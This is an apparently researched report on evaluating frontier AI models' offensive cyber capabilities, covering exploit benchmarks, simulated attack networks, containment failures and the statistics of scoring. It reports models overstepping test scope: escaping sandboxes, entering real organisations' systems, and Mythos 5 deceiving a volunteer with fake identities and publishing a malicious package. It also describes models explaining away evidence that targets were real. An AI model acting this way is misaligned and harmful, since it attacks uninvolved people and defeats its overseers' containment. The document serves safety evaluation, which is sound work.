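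CyberGym's reliance on sanitizers also limits what it can cover. Sanitizers mainly detect memory errors in C and C++ programs, so the suite leaves out flaws in a program's logic, such as one that lets an online shop's customers set their own prices. Focusing on memory errors is reasonable, since they account for more than 70 per cent of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. But a high score on CyberGym is not evidence about the kinds of flaw it excludes.

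In 2025 the best result in the CyberGym paper was 22 per cent. Mythos Preview scored 83 per cent in April 2026, and Microsoft's MDASH system reached almost 96 per cent in July. By September Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from its pre-release tests because the scores were too close to the maximum. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, argues that a test suite can stop being informative before anyone scores 100 per cent, because some of the remaining failures may be caused by faulty items. To find out whether the last 5 per cent of items are hard or broken, an evaluator has to examine them one by one.

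### Writing working exploits: CVE-Bench and ExploitGym

A crash shows that an attacker can reach a flaw, but the crash may be of no further use to them. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can exploit 40 flaws in web applications such as online shops and content management systems. The US government's vulnerability database lists all of them with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. The model receives the address of a running website and a list of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. It succeeds if it achieves any one of them. In the easier version, the model also receives a general description of the flaw.

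The team needed 5 to 24 person-hours to rebuild each vulnerable application and write a reference exploit, which proves that the item is solvable. At that rate, the whole suite took between 200 and 960 person-hours. This skilled work involved reading the patch to find the weakness, working out how the application is put together and devising an attack. Penetration testers do similar work for clients, and this is the clearest case of their experience transferring directly to evaluation.

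Checking whether an attack succeeded takes more than comparing a string. A grading program tests whether the site still responds, whether a forbidden file has appeared and whether the contents of a database table have changed. Each check has to rule out ordinary activity, since a visitor who posts a comment also changes the database. The grading program runs in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the website, so a model that took over the site might be able to interfere with its own grade. The instructions forbid attacks on the grader, but a security tester would also want a technical barrier in case the model disobeys.

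According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later audit found problems with the validity of CVE-Bench's original grading, which version 2.0 corrected. In version 2.1, uploading an arbitrary file no longer counted as success, and the attacker had to run code on the server instead. The best result in 2025 was 13 per cent, from a team of agents given a description of each flaw and five attempts at it. In February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent, but on version 1.0, before the corrections. The improvement is so large that grading faults probably do not explain most of it, but the exact figure is less reliable than the trend.

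*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is larger and harder, with 898 flaws from ordinary programs, from V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code) and from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, so it starts roughly where a successful CyberGym run ends. It has to develop that input into an exploit that runs code without permission on a separate target machine. The target holds a newly generated flag that the model can't read without such an exploit.

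To pass, the model must capture the flag by exploiting the flaw the evaluators meant to test. Real software often has several flaws, and the model may find an easier way in, so a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the model used the intended one. The researchers ran the main test with safety filters off and the software's standard defences disabled, and gave the model up to two hours for each flaw. They then repeated the successful attacks with the defences switched on.

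| Model | Flags captured | Intended flaw exploited | Also succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags by an unintended route. Usually it noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to it. Occasionally it decided that the given flaw was useless and searched the program for new ones. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. A company that wants to know how severe one flaw is should leave these cases out. For an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous the model is, they are some of the most informative results in the study, and the full count of 210 may be the better measure.

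The researchers checked the AI judges against their own reading of 58 successful attempts. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them every time. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw. The researchers had rejected 28 of the 58 attempts, so the Claude judge wrongly accepted about 7 per cent of those it should have rejected. In most of the study both judges graded each attempt and people settled the disagreements, but only the Claude judge graded the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have been wrongly accepted, too few to affect the comparison with GPT-5.5. In September Anthropic used each model to judge its own exploits, which is a weaker check because a model might overlook the same problems when judging an exploit as when writing it.

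The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is also unclear. Most items have no reference exploit, because writing hundreds of them would be extremely difficult, so some of the vulnerabilities in it may be impossible to exploit. Mythos Preview's 157 successes under a two-hour limit are 17 per cent of the suite, but 66 per cent of the 239 items solved across all the study's runs, some of which had a six-hour limit.

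The model's true success rate on exploitable flaws lies between 17 and 66 per cent. The lower figure assumes that all 898 flaws are exploitable, and the higher one assumes that only the 239 solved so far are. Experienced exploit writers could narrow the range by studying a sample of the unsolved flaws and judging which cannot be exploited.

The choice of targets also affects how models rank. Mythos Preview led overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12, so a suite of only kernel flaws would have reversed their ranking. Someone who knows which systems attackers go after can better justify a particular mix of targets.

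Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 outperformed Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, which by then had 869 items. ExploitGym can therefore still distinguish between strong models, unlike Cybench and CyberGym.

### How well these tests suit security teams

Security teams are arguably better equipped for this work than for most other capability testing. A captured flag or a crash is an objective result that is easy to check, and teams can take tasks and difficulty estimates from the competitions and recruit colleagues there. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write that the field needs difficult, realistic tasks from people with deep expertise. When the company launched Mythos Preview, no public exploitation benchmark was hard enough to measure its exploitation ability.

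Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley's ExploitBench shows what such expertise can add. It covers 41 flaws in V8 and divides the path from a crash to full control into 16 steps that a program can verify. An exploit might pass an ordinary check because the model copied a memory address that happens to work once, a shortcut that probably only someone who knows how exploits work would foresee. The grader therefore repeats the attack with the memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that depends on a copied address fails.

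Expertise also helps evaluators interpret the results. In one run, Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. An automatic grader would have recorded an ordinary success, but Lee had once discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

One objection to puzzle suites is that every puzzle has a solution. A competitor knows that there is a way in, while a real attacker may spend days on a system that has none. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, call this a "presumption of guilt". They began with 17 real flaws, which human practitioners had exploited at rates ranging from 30 to 86 per cent. They then placed vulnerable machines among fully patched ones without telling the model how many flaws there were, and put some targets behind firewalls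 that filter web traffic. None of the seven models they tested in 2025 got past a firewall. Those models are now old, but the design is still useful. Penetration testers are well suited to improving it because they regularly search systems that turn out to be secure. PACEbench also includes attacks that move from one machine to another, which evaluators now usually test on larger simulated networks.

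Security experience is less help with contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the answers in training, as it may have when competitors publish their solutions or developers publish their patches. Wang and colleagues looked for contamination in CyberGym by comparing each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9 per cent of the older flaws and 12.5 per cent of the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7 and 5.6 per cent. None of the four models they examined showed a statistically significant difference, but GPT-4.1 had only 142 newer flaws to attempt and reproduced eight, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

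Nobody can repeat this comparison on the original CyberGym with the latest models. Its newest flaw dates from April 2025, and the training data of Mythos 5.1 runs to June 2026, so the benchmark has no flaws from after the model's training period. Evaluators can keep their tasks private, but then outsiders cannot check them. They can also keep adding recent flaws, which security teams are good at finding and rebuilding. But penetration testing does not provide the statistics or the knowledge of training data needed to work out whether a model has memorised an answer.

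New tasks also soon become too easy for the best models. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 attacks against smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. All 12 became known after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers, yet Mythos Preview succeeded in every one.

Other suites have lasted only slightly longer. The best published score on CVE-Bench rose from 13 to 90 per cent in 11 months, and Anthropic retired CyberGym 15 months after it appeared. In an Anthropic test that uses known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in developing exploits became clear only with ExploitBench and ExploitGym, because earlier benchmarks were nearly saturated.

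Developers optimising their systems for public tests may be part of why those tests become too easy, as depthfirst argues. But Anthropic says it did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and attributes the model's hacking skill to general progress. If that is right, even secret tests would become too easy. Giving credit for partial progress can delay this. In ExploitBench, a model that reaches the tenth of 16 steps scores higher than one that stops at the fifth, although both would fail a test that only counted complete exploits.

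Security specialists can also write harder items, but each takes 5 to 24 hours, so they would struggle to keep up by hand. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) used an automated process with AI agents to turn public vulnerability data into 920 test items from 139 projects. The items cover finding and repairing flaws as well as reproducing them. As AI takes over more of the construction, specialists' time may be better spent checking whether a patch is complete, whether an unsolved item can be solved, and whether a model that captured the flag did so by the intended route.

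## Simulated networks and the containment of live attack tests

Most of the suites described so far test one flaw at a time, and a working exploit usually gives an attacker control of a single machine. The data worth stealing tends to be elsewhere on the network, behind other passwords. Evaluators use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can reach it. In the ranges that UK AISI builds, an attack is a chain of steps that begins once the attacker has access to the network.

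A long chain of steps is much harder to complete than any single step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If any failure ends the attempt, the model will finish about 19 per cent of its attempts. If it can notice a failure and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, it will finish about 92 per cent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they are not in a real attack. Still, a range largely measures whether a model can recover from mistakes and keep track of what it has found over many hours, abilities that a single puzzle gives it little chance to show.

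### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The model has to reach a protected internal database and steal its contents. On the way it scouts the network, steals credentials, moves from machine to machine and reverse-engineers software. The route has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

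Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps lets evaluators compare models that never finish, but they also need to look at where a model gets stuck. Mythos Preview got stuck among the office computers in Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, so its failure there showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A later version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

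The Last Ones has no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network.

### Zero Energy

AISI then consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, while building several harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the range and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

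Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company runs its corporate, management and research systems as three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions on a Windows network. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection software looks for malicious activity on the machines. The model starts without an account on the network, using an attacker's computer that can reach it. It has to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research systems.

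AISI did not plant a route to that goal. This answers the objection that every hacking puzzle has a solution, but it makes a failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no route to the goal.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed (12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because the newer models have shown that there is a way in, those failures are now evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol's ability.

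*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model usage. The median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

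Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Although the people who built Zero Energy had plenty of security expertise, AISI overestimated how long it would be useful. Knowing how hard a network is for people to attack apparently doesn't help much in predicting how soon a model will manage it.

### What Zero Energy leaves out

AISI turned off the models' safeguards, as evaluators normally do to measure capability, so the results do not show what the public could get the models to do. It also had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation. That may have helped the attackers, since their goal was to recover a credential.

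Other differences from a real company's network could make Zero Energy easier or harder to attack. It has no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. It also has no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that often give attackers an easy way in, and the lack of these two may make it harder to attack.

A mistake in the range's router had a clearer effect. AISI had intended the models to break into the network's outward-facing machines first. The router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the range, so they could reach protected internal services without breaking into those machines. The results are therefore strong evidence that the two models can get from a foothold inside a hardened network to control of its most sensitive part, but much weaker evidence that they can gain the foothold. The NCSC's review of the network's architecture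 did not prevent this, though such a review would not necessarily catch an error in one router's settings.

The range also had no security staff or AI system to watch for alerts and shut the attacker out, though it did have automatic endpoint protection. How much difference a security team would make depends on the team. Human red teams from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gained domain-level control, meaning control of the central account system, at two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

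Some evidence suggests that recent models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 per cent on evasion, against 51. A range without responders may therefore exaggerate how much more dangerous the newer model is. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". GPT-6 Astra's later success on Zero Energy does not necessarily contradict this, because the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened".

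Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, has built a range with more of the equipment a defender would have. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* describes scoring a model's progress through an Active Directory network from network traffic, machine logs and intrusion-detection sensors, so that a model can't earn credit by falsely claiming success. Evaluators could use the same records to estimate when a competent defender would have noticed the attack. People who have investigated real intrusions are well placed to make that estimate because they know which alerts a busy team acts on.

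### Authorisation when the attacker is a model

When safeguards are off, a test range contains a capable attacker, so evaluators have to control the test as well as score it. Penetration testers already work under written authorisation, with an agreed scope and rules of engagement, and they isolate anything that might spread or do damage.

Human penetration testers have agreed to the scope of a test and could lose their careers, or face prosecution, for ignoring it. They can also phone the client if they find a gap in the instructions. A model working alone for 30 hours usually has nobody to ask, and no contract binds it, so evaluators have to put the scope into its instructions and also build a barrier that holds if the model ignores them.

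Besides the authorisation that an ordinary penetration test requires, evaluators need someone to approve running the model without its safeguards. In August 2026, after Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had attacked a real target during a test, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to the company's chief executive to question how it governed this decision.

### Who built the tests that reached real systems

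Meta's disclosure was one of several in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. All three occurred while the model was in, or interacting with, a test environment belonging to Irregular. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a test by the same partner. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet.

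Irregular had also been testing models for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain name happened to match the fictional target's. CTV News reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that Meta blamed the incident on a misconfiguration by Irregular. In May, Google's models entered three companies' servers during a test run by Irregular, as Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

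In its own case, AISI had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of the models then used that access against real people and organisations.

| Developer of the models | Who built the test environment | Internet access | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | Open by mistake | Entered real organisations' systems in seven runs |
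| OpenAI | Irregular | Open by mistake | Exploited a real website |
| Meta | Irregular | Open by mistake | Exploited a flaw in another company's service |
| Google | Irregular | Apparently open by mistake | Entered three companies' servers |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | Deliberately open | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |

Expertise in hacking was evidently not enough to keep these tests contained. Irregular, a specialist in this field, calls itself the "first frontier security lab", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. AISI has its own cyber experts and a security team.

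The first four rows should not count as four independent failures, though. OpenAI says Irregular told it of related incidents involving other developers "from the same testing environment", so a single error may explain several of them. No one has published how often teams without a security background make similar mistakes, so the cases cannot show that security specialists are worse at containment than anyone else.

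Accounts differ on why the connection was open. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* says the tests allowed internet access in order to measure the models' offensive ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all describe a misconfiguration, but Anthropic also mentions "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Both versions could be partly right if Irregular's staff thought a connection was acceptable and Anthropic's staff thought there was none. The mistake would then be in the agreement between client and tester, which the planning phase of a penetration test is supposed to settle.

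### What ordinary security practice would have prevented

The failures in Irregular's environment were mostly basic. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before a test takes minutes and would probably have revealed the open connection. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of every internet path, live monitoring and closer reading of the logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The earliest case dates from January and Anthropic began its review in late July, so one of these environments had a path to the internet about six months before Anthropic found out.

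The name clash was also avoidable. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" so that nobody can register a public website under them. If the fictional company's address had used one, it could not have matched a real website's. Irregular's engineers could also have checked whether the name was taken.

None of the four prompts Anthropic examined specified which systems were in scope. A penetration tester would expect that information before touching a client's network. Capture-the-flag exercises tend to be looser about scope, since finding an unexpected route is part of the game, but that looseness is a problem when the player can reach the whole internet. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

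AISI came closer to normal practice. Its prompt listed the networks that the models could attack and several systems that they could not, but it did not specify how they could use the internet or prohibit social engineering, which means deceiving people to get access. In a penetration test, the client and the testers would agree on such rules in advance. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice it until 28 July, when they saw unusual data leaving the network. The team contained the activity within about an hour. It was relying on general monitoring, and nobody had built a monitor for the test itself.

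AISI also says that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Security teams normally reassess a risk when the threat changes, so this was a lapse in ordinary practice too. The lapse would have been easy to make, because more capable models could make the test environment more dangerous even if the environment itself stayed the same.

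### What came from the models

Better preparation would have stopped most of these incidents, but poor preparation does not explain why some models misused the access and others did not. AISI ran seven models with open internet access. Its figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, while the other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project, but the volunteer refused.

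The comparison between models is imperfect because some agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, which may have pushed it towards illegitimate ones. However, AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task legitimately.

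Anthropic came to place more blame on its models. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and their written reasoning repeatedly treated the situation as one. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault for tending to explain away evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to risk harm to finish the task.

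The best evidence for this revision comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through its incident with altered evidence. In the original run, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic made it clearer that the repository was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the only problem had been a false belief that it was in a simulation, the weaker evidence should have changed its behavior more.

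Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A written scope would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 needed a barrier. Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30 per cent. Loss-of-control evaluations should measure this conduct, since a hacking score does not.

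A separate incident at OpenAI in July is harder to attribute to poor preparation. Its models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also contrasts this incident with the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic.

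McKerchar (2026), in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a blog post for the security company Sophos, argues that both kinds of incident are mainly about containment and that security fundamentals still decide the outcome. This is convincing for Irregular's environment, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's case, since nobody can patch an unknown flaw. Additional barriers and live monitoring might still have stopped the models after they broke through the first barrier, but evaluators would have had to assume in advance that the first barrier could fail.

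Most penetration testers have little reason to assume that the attacker will try to escape the test environment, because they are the attackers and they trust themselves. Malware analysis is a closer precedent, since its researchers run hostile programs in sealed laboratories and expect them to try to escape. A team could be excellent at breaking into networks but have little experience of containing hostile programs.

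### Isolation and realism

Microsoft benchmarked MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in the kind of isolated environment that these cases call for. The company says it cut the environment off from the internet, strictly controlled the model's tools, code execution and data movement, and kept everything the model produced inside.

This is better practice than leaving the internet open, but it is only weak evidence that Microsoft's AI Red Team contains models better than Irregular does. Irregular's environment was also supposed to be isolated, and no outsider has reported checking Microsoft's. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is also a small model that produced no working exploits on ExploitGym, so it was much less likely than Mythos 5 to find any gap. Microsoft describes the isolation for its benchmark tests but does not say whether it also applied to its security experts' hands-on work.

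Full isolation can also make a model look weaker than it is. A real attacker can look up documentation and download tools, and a model without those resources may fail at a step it could otherwise complete. AISI had allowed internet access for this reason. Evaluators can avoid some of the problem by putting copies of common tools inside the range, or by allowing connections only to a short list of addresses. But even an approved address can be a way out if the model can post there as well as download.

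AISI is building finer network controls into its ranges, along with monitors that can block an action during a test. It will require staff to justify internet access each time, and will check that each task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees on scope with outside testers, how they isolate tests and handle credentials, and when they must stop. Penetration testing agreements have included most of these terms for years.

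## From test scores to a judgement of capability and risk

Once a test is contained and its grading works, evaluators still have to decide what the scores mean. Penetration testing is a poor guide here because it succeeds when the testers find one way in. If they try 200 things and one works, they report that one and the client can fix it. A developer about to release a model often wants to show that the model can't do something, such as help a novice break into a hospital's network. The failed attempts are then the evidence, and they are weak evidence if the testers put little effort into making them succeed.

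### Arguing that a model cannot do something

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could make this argument for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable, and industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use them. In this one, the developer argues from inability, meaning that the model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards.

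The developer begins with a threat model, which the template calls a risk model. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so the evaluators use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges as proxies, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. For each set, they define a limit, which the model exceeds if it raises the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Then they run the tests and argue that they tried hard enough to make the model succeed.

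Each step replaces a broader claim with a narrower one, which may not fully support it. Goemans and colleagues list these weak points, which they call defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model is bad at. A hostile state might train the model further on a private collection of vulnerabilities that the evaluators have never seen. The tests also cover only familiar kinds of attack. To deal with new kinds, the developer would have to monitor the model after release and withdraw it if necessary, despite strong commercial reasons to keep it available.

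The template saves effort by testing the easiest attacks, since a model that can't enable a basic attack probably can't enable a sophisticated one. That assumption is reasonable for people but less so for models, whose skills are more uneven. In AISI's 2026 study *More compute, more capability*, newer models had higher average scores than their predecessors but did worse on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

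Developers of the strongest models can no longer argue that their models generally lack offensive cyber ability, because several models have taken over simulated corporate networks. Arguments from inability still matter for smaller models and for narrower claims, such as that a model can't get past an alert security team. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a new model's offensive ability as "competent but clearly bounded" after tests on 50 challenges from Irregular. "Clearly bounded" is a claim about what the model can't do, so its strength depends on how much the testers did to improve the model's performance.

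### Getting the best out of a model

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can take over a particular web server. They first write a prompt that states the goal, describes the environment and explains how to submit an answer. If the prompt is vague, the model may write an essay on web security instead of attacking the server. They then give the model tools, such as a command line and a vulnerability scanner.

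The harness connects the model to these tools by sending each command to the machine, returning the output and prompting the model for the next step. In a long attack, the record of earlier steps eventually exceeds what the model can read at once. A good harness condenses this record, while a poor one may drop a password that the model found earlier and now needs. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on examples of successful attacks. They set a budget of tokens, turns, time or money, and an attempt that exhausts it without succeeding counts as a failure.

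A mistake in any of these choices usually makes the model look weaker than it is. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash at Google DeepMind and allowed it 30 interactions per challenge, with one command in each. The model solved 11 of 50 challenges. It often mistyped options or invented ones that didn't exist, and each mistake used up an interaction. Some of the failures clearly came from the model, which tended to get stuck trying small variations of the same idea. But with a limit of 30 commands, evaluators can't tell whether a model is stuck or would succeed with 40.

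By March 2026 such limits had a much larger effect. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed models 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically set. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so the last few points take many more tokens, although an average attempt at the full budget still cost only about $10.

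AISI later found that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. Hacking is a good example, since an exploit either runs or produces an error the agent can learn from. On a set of health questions, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within its usual computation budget.

The token budget can greatly change the headline result. AISI often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, AISI estimated a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI has said the suite's longest task takes 12 hours, but the horizon clearly rises with the budget.

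Evaluators can't assume that a model has reached its limit just because its score has stopped rising. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses completed attempts at Cybench puzzles to calculate what a model would have scored with a smaller budget. DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget, but its original run had a low spending cap, so it included little expensive work that a smaller budget would have cut off. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* therefore recommends publishing the full curve of success against computation, along with the rules of the test.

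Testing has no natural stopping point. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to match the effort a motivated attacker would make, but acknowledges that further improvement is always possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores Microsoft's similar commitment at 75 per cent and asks for more detail on the resources attackers are likely to have. People who track criminal groups could supply that detail.

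Irregular's cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a $10 attempt works 5 per cent of the time, a $20 attempt 16 per cent and a $40 attempt 20 per cent. A success then costs an average of $200, $125 and $200 respectively, so an attacker who wants the cheapest break-in would choose the $20 budget. An evaluator who wants to know the model's maximum ability should still test the $40 budget.

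Another approach is to invite outsiders to find out what an AI system can do, so that the developer depends less on the imagination of its own staff. For *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had outside teams build AI agents and enter them in a hacking competition against humans.

Penetration testers can contribute a lot to elicitation. They know which tools an attacker would want, and they can often tell from the record of a failed attempt that the model's approach was right but it lacked one piece of software. Elicitation also involves fine-tuning the model and condensing its working record, but these are machine-learning tasks, and security work provides little practice in either.

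### What a run of failures proves

Evaluators also have to decide how many attempts to make. If a model succeeds on any one attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts (p = 0.05), an attacker who can try 20 times without being caught (k = 20) has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20).

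Now suppose that a model fails every one of n attempts. Its true success rate may still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95 per cent limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 failures the limit is 22 per cent. By the first formula, a model with a 22 per cent success rate has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, so 12 failures can't show that an attacker who keeps trying would fail. It takes 59 consecutive failures to bring the limit below 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it below 1 per cent. The same calculation works for an unbroken run of successes, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on the Zero Energy range is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent.

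Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which may not be true in an evaluation. If a missing tool caused all 12 failures, together they provide only as much evidence as one failure. An earlier attempt can also make a later one easier. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw this in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study by the US research organisation RAND, when one model built on progress that a different model had left on the target. Resetting every machine between attempts prevents this.

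Averaging success rates across tasks causes a less obvious error. Suppose a model succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts at half the tasks in a suite and never succeeds at the other half. Its average is 5 per cent, so the first formula predicts that it will solve 64 per cent of the tasks if it has 20 attempts at each. It will actually solve about 88 per cent of the first half and none of the second, or 44 per cent overall. Evaluators need to apply the formula to each task separately.

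The success rate also applies only to the token budget used in the test. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A hundred failures at 2.5 million tokens would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 3 per cent for that budget, but would be no evidence about the rate at 50 million. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show that budgets matter but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

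### Comparing models with people

A score of 30 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how people score on the same tasks, so the safety-case template needs human baselines. To find out whether a model lifts a non-expert to apprentice level, evaluators have to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search.

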